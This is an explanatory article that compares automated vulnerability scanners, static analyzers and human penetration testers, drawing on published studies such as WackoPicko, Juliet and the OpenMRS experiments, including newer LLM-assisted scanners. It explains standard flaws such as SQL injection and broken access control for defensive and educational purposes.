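# Automated vulnerability scanners and human penetration testers: what each finds in software, and how they are combined

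## What counts as a vulnerability, and how test methods are compared

Software security testing is the search for flaws in a program or system that an attacker could use. The owner, or someone the owner authorises, tries to find these flaws before an attacker does. Tools do part of this work. Scanners probe a running system from outside, static analyzers examine code without running it, and fuzzers run a program on very many generated inputs and check for failures. People also look for flaws, mainly through penetration tests, which are authorised attacks by skilled testers within an agreed scope and time. Since about 2024, AI agents have done some of this testing too. These are language models that work in a loop with tools, so they can read code, run commands and act on the results.

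Which test method finds the most flaws depends heavily on what counts as a flaw and on who is counting.

### Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to read, change or disrupt something they should not. Official definitions vary, and the security glossary kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists eighteen from different government documents. Most describe a weakness that somebody or something could exploit. However, one is just "The inability to withstand adversity", and another covers only *known* weaknesses, which excludes flaws nobody has noticed.

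Suppose a clinic's website has a box where staff type a patient's surname. The program pastes whatever they type into a database command that finds every patient with that surname. If someone instead types a fragment of database language, such as `x' OR '1'='1`, the command finds every patient whose surname is x or for whom 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every patient. This is a coding bug called SQL injection (SQL is the language of the command). NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* classifies it as insufficient input validation.

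A design flaw, by contrast, can exist even when every line of code does what its author intended. A patient logs in to the same website and opens her own record, at an address that ends in 1041. She changes the number to 1042, which is also a valid record number, and gets a stranger's record. The server checked that she had logged in, but nobody had planned for it to check whose record she was requesting.

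An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to cause harm. In these two cases, the exploits are a few typed characters and a changed digit. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers did not know about when somebody found it.

Security people need names for kinds of flaw and for individual cases. CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is a community-developed list of the kinds, in which SQL injection is CWE-89 and a password written directly into source code is CWE-798. Each entry describes the mistake, its usual consequences and ways to prevent it, and gives real cases. CWE's *FAQ* (2009) describes a weakness as a general type of developer error, possibly with no security relevance, that can become a vulnerability once it is in deployed software where attackers may reach it. Unsafe query code in a script that only its author runs is a weakness but probably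 not a vulnerability.

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a catalogue of individual vulnerabilities that gives each publicly disclosed one an identifier, such as CVE-2020-29380. The organisations that issue these identifiers, many of which make the software themselves, follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). Under these rules, flaws get separate identifiers if they are independently fixable, meaning that a developer could fix one without fixing the other. If ten products share the same flawed code, they share one identifier. Products that were never publicly available should get none, so an in-house program at the clinic could have many vulnerabilities and add nothing to the CVE total.

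OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, keeps a much shorter list for web applications, the OWASP Top Ten. The current edition, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), ranks ten broad categories of risk that cover 248 of the 968 weakness types in the CWE dictionary. Broken access control, which includes the patient-record flaw, ranks first, and injection ranks fifth. OWASP filled eight of the ten places using contributed data on more than 2.8 million applications. It filled the other two from a survey of practitioners, because the data mostly reflect what the industry can test automatically, and OWASP estimates that a new kind of test takes weeks to years to be added to the tools.

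### Ways of looking

Test methods differ in whether a tool or a person does the searching, and in whether the searcher has the source code.

| | Without source code | With source code |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | Scanner, or DAST (dynamic application security testing) | Static analyzer, or SAST (static application security testing) |
| Manual | Black-box penetration test | Code review, white-box penetration test |

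Fuzzers and AI agents can work in either column. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) used much the same scheme in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* to compare four methods on OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system. They also separated dynamic methods, which run the software, from static ones, which do not. This is close to the source-code distinction but not identical, since a static tool can analyse a compiled program when the tester has no source code.

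Automated and manual testing overlap more than the table shows. Somebody has to set up a tool and review its output, and PCI SSC's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) describes a penetration test as a manual process that may include scanning. (PCI SSC is the council that writes security standards for businesses handling payment cards.) The guidance also sorts penetration tests by what the client tells the testers beforehand: nothing in a black-box test, some details in a grey-box test, and up to full details in a white-box test. PCI SSC sees very little value in black-box tests for its own purposes, because testers need extra time and money to learn what the client could have told them.

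Manual testers also work in two styles. In systematic testing, they write the test cases before running them, often from a published checklist, which makes the work repeatable and spreads it evenly. In one test case used by Elder and colleagues, an administrator tries to create a user with the password "Passw0rd", to see whether the system rejects a common password. Two people ran every case independently, and a third reran any case on which they disagreed. In exploratory testing, testers invent tests as they go, based on experience, hunches and the result of the last attempt, so the findings depend far more on who the tester is.

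"Scanning" covers two different jobs. The first is looking for known vulnerabilities. As NIST describes it, the scanner identifies a machine's operating system and major applications, sometimes from the version number the software sends when contacted, and matches them against a database of known flaws. This is fast and works well for finding missing patches. But an administrator can alter the version number, and the scanner can't detect flaws that are missing from its database, which has no entry for something like the clinic's home-made website.

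The second job is to search for vulnerabilities that nobody has reported yet. A web scanner sends hostile input, such as the surname trick, to each form field and parameter it can reach, and checks the responses for signs that an attack worked. It can find new instances of a familiar weakness, but not a weakness for which nobody has written a rule.

Buyers often confuse a vulnerability scan with a penetration test. PCI SSC's *ASV Resource Guide* (2024) likens the scan to turning a doorknob to see whether the door is locked, and the penetration test to trying to pick the lock. The analogy fits scanners that look up known flaws in a database better than web scanners, which do try some attacks. According to NIST, a scanner checks only for the possible existence of a vulnerability, while a penetration tester exploits it to confirm that it is there. Most penetration testers also look for combinations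 of flaws that together give more access than any single one would. The 2015 PCI SSC guidance calls for scans at least every quarter, taking seconds to minutes per machine, and penetration tests at least once a year, each lasting days or weeks.

### Precision, recall and the oracle

Precision and recall measure how well a method did. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real, and recall is the share of the real vulnerabilities that the method reported.

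Suppose an application has exactly 50 vulnerabilities. If a tool reports 40 findings, of which 30 are real, its precision is 30/40, or 0.75, and its recall is 30/50, or 0.60. If a human tester reports 10 findings, all real, the tester's precision is 1.0 and recall is 10/50, or 0.20. Despite this low recall, the tester may find vulnerabilities that the tool missed. If 6 of the tester's 10 were also among the tool's 30, the other 4 bring the total to 34 and the combined recall to 34/50, or 0.68.

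Working out either number requires a way to decide whether a test exposed a real failure, which testers call an oracle. When a program crashes, the crash is the oracle. The surname box is almost as easy, since a page full of strangers' names or a database error reveals the failure. In the patient-record case, however, the server returns an ordinary page, and only someone who knows whose record 1042 is can see that anything went wrong. A tool can make that check only after a person has told it which records belong to which account. Much of the difference between what tools find and what people find comes from this difficulty in recognizing failures.

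Precision can be measured, but the work is tedious. It requires triage, which means checking reported findings for truth, duplication and severity before anyone fixes them. Elder and colleagues did this for two web scanners on OpenMRS. ZAP, a free scanner, produced 550 alerts, of which 522 were true, a precision of 0.95. A commercial scanner they did not name produced 2,862, of which 265 were true, a precision of 0.09.

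That gap is weaker evidence about the two products than it seems, because one type of alert accounted for 2,537 of the commercial scanner's total. These alerts reported path traversal, in which an attacker tricks a server into handing over files from outside the intended folder. Of these, 2,484 were false, and the other 53 pointed to flaws other than path traversal. Without this alert type, the scanner's precision rises to roughly two thirds. A tool's measured precision therefore depends on its settings and the target it is tested on.

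The figure also depends on what counts as a true alert. Elder and colleagues accepted an alert as true if the problem could lead to a breach, even if they could not yet exploit it or the tool had mislabeled it. A team that required a working exploit would have reached lower figures from the same alerts.

Recall is much harder to measure. The calculation above works only because the example gives the total number of vulnerabilities, 50, and nobody knows that total for real software. Testers can check every finding a method reports, but not the vulnerabilities it missed. OWASP says there are important risks "we may never be able to reliably test".

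Researchers have three ways to get a total against which to measure recall, none of them very good. They can plant flaws in a program and count how many a method finds, but this measures performance only on the kinds of flaw people think to plant. They can take an old version of a program and use the vulnerabilities in it that have since received CVE identifiers. That list includes only vulnerabilities somebody eventually found, so it overstates the recall of any method that resembles the ones used to find them. Or they can pool the findings of several methods and treat the pool as the total. The pool is nearly always too small, which makes recall too high. In the example, the tool's recall against the pooled 34 would be 30/34, or 0.88, when its true recall is 0.60.

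The overlap between two methods gives some information about how many vulnerabilities both missed. The tool found 6 of the tester's 10 vulnerabilities, or 60%. If those 10 were a fair sample of everything in the application, the tool's 30 would be about 60% of the total, so the total would be about 50. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. But the estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. A tester who deliberately looks for what tools miss reduces the overlap, which makes the estimate too high. With an overlap of 2 instead of 6, it would be 150. Flaws that neither method could find make the estimate too low.

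### Why raw counts mislead

Because recall can't be measured, people compare methods by counting what each one found, but the count depends on whether they count alerts or vulnerabilities. On OpenMRS, the two web scanners produced a total of 787 true alerts, which Elder and colleagues reduced to 23 vulnerabilities. ZAP's 522 true alerts came to 12 vulnerabilities, and a single misconfiguration accounted for 111 of those alerts. Static analyzers can also inflate the count. If a malicious script stored in one part of an application runs in another, a tester will probably report one vulnerability, while a static analyzer may raise two alerts, one where the program accepts the script and one where it displays it.

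OWASP had the same problem with its contributors. Manual testers tend to list a recurring flaw once, while automated tools list every instance separately. For its ranking, OWASP therefore counts each affected application once, whether the weakness appears in it four times or 4,000 times.

That remedy is too crude for comparing methods on a single application, and Elder and colleagues borrowed the independent-fixability rule from an earlier version of the CVE rules. Applying this rule still takes judgement. They had counted three vulnerabilities on three different pages until students helping to fix them pointed out that all three came from one error in a shared search function. Two careful teams could also publish different totals from the same alerts if they treat doubtful cases differently. When Elder and colleagues were unsure whether two findings were distinct, they generally kept them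 separate, whereas the current CVE Program rules call for a single identifier when the issuer is uncertain.

A count also gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a critical one, and the severity labels that might correct for this are not very reliable. Static analyzers rated 233 findings on OpenMRS as high severity or worse, all involving forged requests, in which another website tricks a user's browser into sending a command. One of the web scanners had rated a similar flaw as low, and Elder and colleagues moved all 233 into the less severe group. They also downgraded error messages that reveal details of the source code after the OpenMRS team pointed out that the code is public, though the same messages might matter in a closed-source product.

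Severity labels can also understate risk. NIST warns that several low-risk vulnerabilities may combine into a serious one, and that a scanner that rates each separately can give the assessor false confidence. For example, if a tester can reach a patient database only by exploiting three minor flaws in sequence, a scanner that finds all three will still rate each as minor.

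## Web and network scanners: how they probe a running system and what they miss

Network scanners mostly look for known vulnerabilities in widely used software. Web scanners look for new ones in a particular application, which is much harder. Most research on what scanners miss is about web scanners.

### Network scanners and known vulnerabilities

A network scanner starts from a list of machine addresses. It tries to connect to each machine on many ports, the numbered channels through which programs accept traffic, and records which ones answer. It then identifies the program behind each open port from its greeting or quirks in its replies, and looks up the version in its database. Scanners also check configurations by comparing what they observe with a list of bad settings, such as an outdated encryption protocol or a factory-set password.

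Version numbers can mislead even when nobody has altered them. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, affected versions 1.0.1 to 1.0.1f. The Linux distribution Debian fixed its own copy without moving to a newer release, so a patched machine could still show version 1.0.1e, and a scanner that relied on that number would report a flaw that was no longer there. A more reliable check sends the malformed request that triggers Heartbleed and tests whether the server returns more data than it should. But someone has to write such a check for each flaw, and for some flaws a realistic check could crash the machine.

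Giving the scanner a login removes much of this guesswork, because it can then read the machine's settings files and its list of installed packages, including the distributor's own patch numbers. It can also find outdated software that doesn't accept network connections, such as an old PDF reader. A scan without a login shows roughly what an outside attacker could learn, which is useful but leaves out a lot.

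A scan can miss even a well-known flaw. In 2017, attackers stole personal data on more than 140 million people from Equifax, a US credit bureau, through a known flaw that it had not patched. Its former chief executive told Congress that the company had scanned for the flaw but did not find it.

### The crawl, inject and infer cycle

A web scanner tests a site by attacking it rather than by looking up known vulnerabilities. *Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (Doupé, Cova and Vigna, 2010) describes a scanner as having three modules. A crawler starts at one address, follows every link it can find and lists every place where the site accepts input. An attack module sends hostile strings to each of those inputs, and an analysis module checks the responses for signs that an attack worked.

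Scanners also look for signs other than database errors, depending on the attack. To test for cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker gets a website to send a malicious script to another user's browser, the scanner submits a script and checks whether it comes back intact. When a successful attack changes nothing on the page, the scanner can check for a delay in the response. Burp, a commercial scanner, found one flaw by injecting a command that slowed the response by making the server contact itself 100 times.

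Most scanners take their attack strings from prepared lists. *AWE* (2026), a paper on AI agents for web testing, points out that these scanners therefore can't create a new string when an application filters input in an unusual way, and that they raise false alarms when harmless behaviour matches a known pattern.

### Eleven scanners on WackoPicko

To measure what scanners miss, Doupé and colleagues built a photo-sharing site called WackoPicko and planted 16 vulnerabilities in it. Users can upload pictures, comment on them and buy high-quality copies. They ran eight commercial and three open-source scanners on the site, priced from free to more than $30,000.

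Each scanner ran in three modes. In the simplest, it had only the site's address. In another, it also had a username and password. In the guided mode, a person first browsed to the vulnerable pages, uploaded a picture and bought a different one while the scanner recorded the traffic. The table shows how many scanners found each flaw.

| Planted flaw | Found from the address alone | Found in any mode |
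|---|---|---|
| Reflected XSS (the script returns in the immediate response) | 10 | 11 |
| Stored XSS (the site saves the script and displays it later) | 5 | 10 |
| SQL injection in the login form | 6 | 11 |
| Command injection | 1 | 1 |
| File inclusion (the server runs an attacker's file) | 4 | 4 |
| File exposure (the server reveals its own files) | 4 | 4 |
| XSS behind a form built by JavaScript | 3 | 3 |
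| XSS behind a form in Flash, a browser plug-in since abandoned | 0 | 6 |
| Each of the eight other flaws | 0 | 0 |

No scanner found more than six of the 16 flaws, a recall of 0.375. Human help raised the average from 3 flaws per scanner to about 4.5, mostly because scanners found flaws that other scanners had already found without help. It exposed only one flaw that none of the eleven scanners had found unaided, the XSS behind Flash.

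False alarms varied even more than detections. Milescan raised none in any mode, while Webinspect raised between 215 and 317. Across all the scanners, most false alarms were reports that the server was leaking the locations of its files. In some cases, the scanner had entered a file name in the site's guestbook while testing for another flaw, then found the name on the page and reported a leak.

Doupé and colleagues also had the site examined by a group of students with average security skills, who found 15 of the 16 flaws. This total combines the students' findings, so the fair comparison is with all eleven scanners together, which found eight. The gap also depends on which flaws the researchers chose to plant. The scanners would have done much better if all 16 had been simple injection flaws.

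### Why half the flaws went undetected

The best-known conclusion of the WackoPicko study is that crawling is as hard and as important as detection. A scanner will miss any flaw on a page it never reaches. Some of the crawling failures were basic. Burp and another scanner did not recognise the guestbook's multi-line text box as an input. A third filled in one required field at a time and left the other blank, so the site rejected every entry. No scanner could upload a picture without being shown how, and one ran out of memory on a calendar in which every day linked to the next.

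Crawling failures don't explain every missed flaw. In the guided mode, a person did most of the crawling, and eight flaws still went undetected. AppScan and Webinspect, once shown how, uploaded 324 and 166 pictures without finding the flaw in the upload form. NTOSpider logged in as the administrator by guessing "admin" for both the username and password, but did not report a problem. These scanners reached the flaws, and NTOSpider even exploited one, but they had no check that identified the result as a flaw.

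Stored attacks are harder for scanners to recognize because the evidence appears later and somewhere else. On WackoPicko, users preview a picture comment before confirming it, and the preview made scripts harmless but the final page did not. Webinspect posted a comment containing a working attack but failed to report it. Doupé and colleagues think most scanners found the preview safe and stopped testing the field. A stored SQL injection was even harder to find because the hostile text had to be entered as a first name at registration and took effect only on a page listing users with similar names. Five scanners created accounts, but none found the flaw.

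Access rules cause scanners a different problem. WackoPicko has a flaw like the one in the clinic's patient records. The address of a sample profile contains the user number 1, and anyone who changes the number can view another profile without logging in. Only three scanners tried another number, and only one of those found a valid profile. It received an ordinary page that didn't indicate a login should have been required. WackoPicko also lets a customer apply the same discount coupon repeatedly until the order costs nothing. To recognize this flaw, a scanner would have to know that a coupon is meant to work only once.

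### Other test sites, and a repeat in 2018

WackoPicko is a single site, so results from other targets matter. *State of the art automated black-box web application vulnerability testing* (Bau, Bursztein and colleagues, 2010) tested eight leading commercial scanners on old versions of Drupal, phpBB and WordPress with known flaws, and on a custom test site with about 90 flaws. The scanners detected about half of the XSS and SQL injection flaws in the old applications, according to a summary in *Why Johnny Still Can’t Pentest* (Khalil, 2018). Their average detection rate on the test site was below 50%.

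No scanner was among the best three in every category, which is a reason to run more than one. Here too, the scanners were weak at detecting stored flaws. Bau and colleagues also planted a script that recorded users' keystrokes on the login page, and no scanner detected it. They suspected that the payment-card security standard did not require the check. If so, the gap reflects vendors' choices about what to build as well as technical difficulty.

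Khalil's own study, a master's thesis, repeated the WackoPicko test with five open-source scanners and a newer version of Burp. All six missed the same eight flaws that every scanner had missed in 2010. Five of the scanners created accounts on the site, 364 of them in one case, but none logged in with them. Khalil infers that they had filled in the registration form without recognizing its purpose.

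Careful configuration improved the WackoPicko results of three of the six scanners. Khalil set each scanner to its strongest attacks, adjusted its crawler and, where the tool allowed it, browsed the missed pages by hand. Burp gained the most, going from 37.5% of the flaws to 50%, including every flaw that any of the scanners could find.

The same tools did far better on WAVSEP, a benchmark with 1,220 vulnerable test cases and no crawling obstacles. ZAP, the free scanner from the OpenMRS experiment, detected almost 80% of them, and the six scanners together detected them all. Configuring Skipfish raised its detection rate from 4% to 62.6%. These figures are strict, since Khalil counted a flaw as missed if the scanner gave it the wrong label. Even so, the WAVSEP results alone could give a buyer too favorable a view of scanners, because the same tools still missed half of the vulnerabilities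 in WackoPicko.

Khalil also argues from theory that scanners are bound to miss vulnerabilities. Deciding whether an arbitrary program has a vulnerability is at least as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running, which Alan Turing proved no general procedure can do. This rules out a perfect scanner for all programs, but it doesn't establish whether a real scanner will miss half the flaws or one in a hundred.

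### Scanners with AI-driven crawling

Language models can help crawlers that can't interpret forms. Stafeev, Recktenwald and colleagues (2025), in *YURASCANNER*, describe a scanner that reads an application's menus and links, prompts a language model to list the tasks a user could perform there, and then prompts it for the next click towards completing each task. To reach one flaw they found, a crawler had to open three menu pages, press a button to create a coupon, fill in a form and save it. A crawler that picks links at random or works through a queue is unlikely to perform those six steps in order.

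YuraScanner uses the attack module of an older scanner, Black Widow, so differences in their results come mostly from crawling. YuraScanner found 12 previously unknown XSS vulnerabilities and Black Widow found 3, including 2 that YuraScanner also found. YuraScanner's navigation was still unreliable, and it completed only 667 of 1,818 tasks (37%). Stafeev and colleagues count 61% of the valid tasks as successful, but this includes tasks that stopped one step short.

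Another LLM-driven scanner, described in *Unlocking User-oriented Pages* (2025), doubled average page coverage in its developers' own tests. Its code was not public, so it is missing from the broadest recent comparison, in *SpiderSapien* (2026). For that comparison, Olsson, Eriksson and colleagues ran seven scanners for eight hours each on nine real open-source applications, including WordPress and the conference-management system HotCRP, and checked every reported XSS flaw by hand.

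ZAP and Wapiti, another established open-source scanner, found no XSS in any of the nine applications. YuraScanner found 24 flaws, all in one online shop. SpiderSapien, the researchers' own scanner, found 32 across seven applications. It uses a language model mainly to fill in forms. It finds things to click by checking the signals a human user would see, such as whether the cursor turns into a pointer. In separate tests, the form-filling increased code coverage by 42% on average, and the better detection of clickable elements, which doesn't use AI, increased it by 32%.

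The winning tool's developers produced these numbers, mostly from single runs, and the results were not very stable. On the project-management application Leantime, SpiderSapien found two XSS flaws in the main evaluation and nine in a repeat. In the main evaluation, it changed the current username before reaching the vulnerable form. The language model then classified the form as too dangerous to submit, so the scanner skipped it. In the repeat, the scanner reached the form before changing the username.

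Better crawlers can also do more damage. SpiderSapien found and ran the update function of a photo-gallery application, which broke the application beyond recovery. No other scanner had got far enough to do this. YuraScanner had earlier deleted its own user account. An owner would be wise to run such a tool on a copy of the site.

Scanners still struggle to reach deep pages. YuraScanner never completed a paper submission in HotCRP, so it missed many of the pages that become available afterwards. In a small file-management application where the researchers could list every relevant state by hand, all seven scanners together reached only 16 of 39. All seven also missed a simple XSS flaw in the settings form of DokuWiki, a wiki program. SpiderSapien entered a plausible folder path, but the server rejected the form because the folder didn't exist. Changing only the site's title would have worked.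 The language model used was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might well do better. Conventional scanners have made less progress on deep pages. *WebMaze* (2026), a paper on defending websites against LLM-based scanners, still lists multi-step workflows as a common obstacle for conventional ones.

Language models can also perform the infer step, with mixed results so far. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, tested Burp on 200 labelled cases from two deliberately vulnerable training sites. Burp reported 70 of the 87 real flaws and raised 21 false alarms, for a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.77. Language models used alone caught at least 95% of the real flaws but flagged between 50% and 85% of the harmless cases.

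Sun and colleagues then had a language model recheck each of Burp's reports by resending the request and reading the response. Their best prompt removed 10 of the 21 false alarms but also rejected 16 of the 70 real flaws. Most people doing triage would probably rather read 10 false alarms than miss 16 real flaws. The test was also relatively easy, because each flaw Burp detected took only one request to trigger.

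None of these recent benchmarks measures whether a scanner can recognise a broken access rule. YuraScanner and SpiderSapien look only for XSS, and Sun and colleagues' cases cover XSS, SQL injection, command injection and file inclusion. AI-driven crawling makes a scanner more likely to reach another patient's record. A language model might also guess from the record's contents that it should be private, as AI agents working as penetration testers sometimes do, but the page doesn't contain the clinic's rules about who may see it.

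## Static analyzers: searching code without running it

A static analyzer avoids the crawling problems of web scanners because it examines the program's code, including the code behind every page. It can also check an unfinished program that can't run yet. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) reports that analyzers can get through a large codebase in less than an hour. But because an analyzer doesn't carry out attacks, it can only report that code looks vulnerable, and its results depend on its rules about what vulnerable code looks like.

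### Pattern matching and taint analysis

The surname search on the clinic's website might look like this:

```
1  surname = request.get("surname")
2  query = "SELECT * FROM patients WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
3  database.execute(query)
```

Line 1 reads what the user typed, line 2 pastes it into a database command, and line 3 runs the command.

The simplest analyzers match patterns in the text of the code. A rule might flag every line that contains both `SELECT` and a plus sign, because programmers often create injection flaws by joining pieces of text into a command. This rule correctly flags line 2. It would also flag a line that adds a table name chosen by the programmer, which no attacker can influence. Flawfinder, a free analyzer for C and C++, has a list of functions that have often led to vulnerabilities. It looks for calls to them and uses the arguments to estimate how risky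 each call is.

Taint analysis instead tracks untrusted data from the place where it enters the program to a place where it could do harm. Its rules list sources (functions that bring in untrusted data), sinks (functions that are dangerous if such data reaches them) and sanitizers (functions that make the data safe). Here `request.get` is a source and `database.execute` is a sink. The analysis goes through the fragment as follows:

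1. On line 1, `surname` receives its value from a source, so the analyzer marks it as tainted.
2. On line 2, `query` includes `surname`, so it becomes tainted too.
3. On line 3, `query` reaches a sink, so the analyzer reports a possible SQL injection and lists the three lines as the path.

Suppose a programmer adds `if not letters_only(surname): stop()` after line 1. The clinic's own function `letters_only` rejects anything except letters, so the attack, which needs a quotation mark, no longer works. But an analyzer that has no rule for `letters_only` still finds a path from source to sink and reports it, which is now a false alarm.

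A different change produces a miss. Suppose the search page saves the surname so that staff can repeat their last search from another page:

```
settings.save("last_search", request.get("surname"))   # search page

surname = settings.load("last_search")                 # repeat page
query = "SELECT * FROM patients WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
database.execute(query)
```

The typed text still reaches the database command, but it goes through storage first. If the rules list only web requests as sources, the analyzer treats the value loaded from storage as safe and reports nothing. The stored SQL injection in WackoPicko, which no scanner found, had a similar structure.

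Correcting either mistake makes the opposite one more likely. If the clinic lists `letters_only` as a sanitizer, the false alarm disappears, but the analyzer will miss a real injection if somebody later changes the function to allow apostrophes in names like O'Brien. Listing `settings.load` as a source lets the analyzer find the stored attack, but it also flags harmless queries that use stored settings.

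Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java*, found a weakness in a rule of CodeQL, an analyzer whose rules are database-style queries. The rule tracks user input into file paths, but it counts the input as safe if the program checks or cleans it in any way. For example, a program might delete every `../`, the sequence that moves up one folder, but an attacker can type `..././`, and the deletion leaves `../` behind.

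Taint analysis is little help in finding the clinic's patient-record flaw, because the record number can reach the database by a safe route. The flaw is a missing check, which the analyzer can't detect unless someone has written down which records need that check.

### Why every analyzer makes mistakes

Every static analyzer will, on some programs, raise a false alarm, miss a flaw or fail to give an answer. To see why, suppose line 3 of the original fragment comes after a call to `mystery()`, which stands for any harmless piece of code. The program is vulnerable if `mystery()` eventually finishes, but not if it runs forever, because then line 3 never runs. An analyzer that was right for every possible `mystery()` could therefore tell whether any piece of code finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

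Static analyzers have to balance missed flaws against false alarms. An analyzer could avoid missing anything by flagging every line, or avoid false alarms by flagging none, but neither would be useful. Researchers call an analyzer sound if it misses no flaw of the kinds it covers. A sound analyzer has to allow for every path the program might take, and it usually includes some paths the program can't take, which can cause false alarms.

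An analyzer can also leave some questions unanswered. Since 2008, NIST has hosted the Static Analysis Tool Expositions (SATE), trials that run many analyzers on shared test code. The sixth, which Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023) describe in *SATE VI Report*, included a separate track for sound analyzers, which evaluated two tools, Astrée and Frama-C. The criteria required a tool's findings to all be correct, but to cover only most of the relevant places in the code. This is consistent with Turing's result, because a tool can give no finding for the hard cases.

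Most commercial tools are not built to find every error. The developers of Coverity, a commercial analyzer, explain in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010) that they tried to find as many serious errors as possible with few false alarms, not to prove that none remained. Their tool ignored constructs that caused many false alarms, and sometimes skipped whole files. This approach was controversial among researchers in about 2000, but nearly standard in commercial products by 2010.

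More sophisticated analysis doesn't necessarily find more flaws. *Testing Static Analysis Tools* (Zitser, Lippmann and Leek, 2004) describes an earlier comparison in which three text-matching tools, including Flawfinder, had higher detection rates than two more sophisticated tools, but also more false alarms. In Lipp and colleagues' tests, Flawfinder found more flaws than Infer, Meta's analyzer, which uses formal logic to check how a program handles memory, even though the two flagged about the same number of functions.

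### Results on planted flaws

The best-known set of planted flaws is the Juliet suite, which the US National Security Agency created. *Using the Juliet Test Suite to compare Static Security Scanners* (Wagner and Sametinger, 2014) reports that it has about 57,000 test cases in C and C++ and 24,000 in Java. A typical case has a "bad" function with one known flaw and "good" functions with nearly the same logic but no flaw. A program can therefore score an analyzer by counting how many functions of each kind the analyzer flags.

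*On the capability of static code analysis to detect security vulnerabilities* (Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi, 2015) tested three widely used, unnamed commercial analyzers on more than 28,000 Juliet test cases, covering only weakness types that all three tools were supposed to detect.

| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++: bad functions detected | 25% | 32% | 59% |
| C/C++: good functions flagged | 35% | 12% | 7% |
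| Java: bad functions detected | 14% | 26% | 3% |
| Java: good functions flagged | 10% | 19% | 1% |

All three tools missed every example of six of the 22 C/C++ weakness types and two of the 19 Java types.

Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi conclude that the tools detected flaws no better than random guessing, because recall was mostly below 50%. That comparison is misleading because it leaves out false alarms. Flagging half of all functions at random would catch half the bad ones, but would also flag half the good ones. Tool C did far better than that on C/C++. Tool A flagged good C/C++ functions more often than it detected bad ones, but the study counted a detection only if the tool named the right weakness type or a close relative, while it counted any security warning in a good function as a false alarm.

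Juliet also greatly overstates the precision a tool would have on real code. About a third of the functions in the C/C++ test were flawed, and Tool C's precision was 82%. In the real programs that Lipp and colleagues used, only about 4 functions in 1,000 had a known vulnerability. If Tool C kept the same detection and false-alarm rates there, it would detect 2 or 3 of those 4 and flag about 70 of the other 996, for a precision of roughly 3%. Another commercial analyzer had a precision of 2% to 26% on three real medical-record systems.

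Planted flaws are also usually easier to find. Each Juliet case is only a page or two long, and its creators chose weakness types partly because existing tools could detect them. In the SATE VI trials, tools found simple bugs more readily than complex ones, and their detection rates for injected bugs differed from those for bugs already in the code. Delaitre and colleagues conclude that the injected bugs need to be better.

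Two examples from Li and colleagues show why real flaws are harder to detect than planted ones. In a planted path traversal flaw, the program reads a cookie and uses its value in a file name a few lines later. In a real one, one method cleans up a path inadequately and stores it in an object, and a separate method later uses that path to open a resource. To find the real flaw, an analyzer has to connect the two methods and recognise that the cleaning is inadequate. CodeQL and SpotBugs (another free analyzer, run with a security plug-in) detected all the planted path traversal flaws but only 16.7% of the real ones.

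### Results on real vulnerabilities

Lipp and colleagues tested five free analyzers and a commercial one on 192 catalogued vulnerabilities in 27 open-source programs, almost all written in C. Li and colleagues tested seven free analyzers on 165 catalogued vulnerabilities in Java programs. In both studies, the share of vulnerabilities that the analyzers missed depends heavily on what counts as a detection.

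| Language and what counted as a detection | Missed by the best single tool | Missed by all tools together |
|---|---|---|
| C: any warning in at least one affected function | 47% | 30% |
| C: the right class of weakness in at least one affected function | 70% | 57% |
| C: the right class in every affected function | 80% | 69% |
| Java: the right type of weakness in at least one affected function | 87% | 71% |

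The first row is lenient because it counts a warning about an unrelated problem in the same function as a detection. The last row is stricter because Li and colleagues checked by hand that each tool had named the correct weakness. The Java analyzer Semgrep detected 60 vulnerabilities on the loosest count, which accepts any warning in the right file, but only 9 remained after the manual check.

Running several tools finds more vulnerabilities but creates a lot of extra review work. On the generous count for C, the best combination found 34 more vulnerabilities than the best single tool and flagged another 15% of all functions. That is about 8,000 more functions to review, or more than 200 for each extra vulnerability. The combined results might have been slightly better if CodeQL had worked on every program, but it produced no output on the programs containing 59 of the 192 vulnerabilities,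 even after more than two weeks.

The C analyzers did best on memory errors and missing checks for exceptional conditions. Of the 19 vulnerabilities in the test set that involved badly validated input or faulty control flow, all six tools together flagged two under the correct vulnerability class.

Of the 165 Java vulnerabilities, 38 were in jackson-databind, a widely used data-conversion library, and no tool detected any of them. Without that project, the tools together would have missed about 62% instead of 71%, which is still a poor result. Their scores on the benchmark of 2,740 short artificial cases did not predict this. Contrast had the best overall score on that benchmark but found only one of the 165 real vulnerabilities. Horusec, which mostly matches text patterns, found the most, with 21.

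Li and colleagues also ran the tools on the patched version of each program. SpotBugs still reported 16 of the 17 vulnerabilities it had detected before the fix. It had probably matched a suspicious kind of code without detecting what made that code unsafe. Horusec did better, repeating 6 of its 21 reports.

These studies may underrate static analysis because a flaw that an analyzer finds and a programmer fixes before release never gets a CVE identifier. Catalogued vulnerabilities are therefore more likely to be ones that the developers' own tools missed.

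### How developers respond to alerts

An alert helps only if a developer acts on it. Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Why Don’t Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, interviewed 20 developers, 16 of them professionals at one large company. All 20 thought the tools were worth using, but 14 complained about the output, including its volume and false alarms, and 19 said the warnings often didn't include enough information for them to understand the problem or know what to do about it. One developer described a long list of warnings as "a bunch of junk to sift through". All 20 had at least tried such tools, so the study doesn't show why other developers never do.

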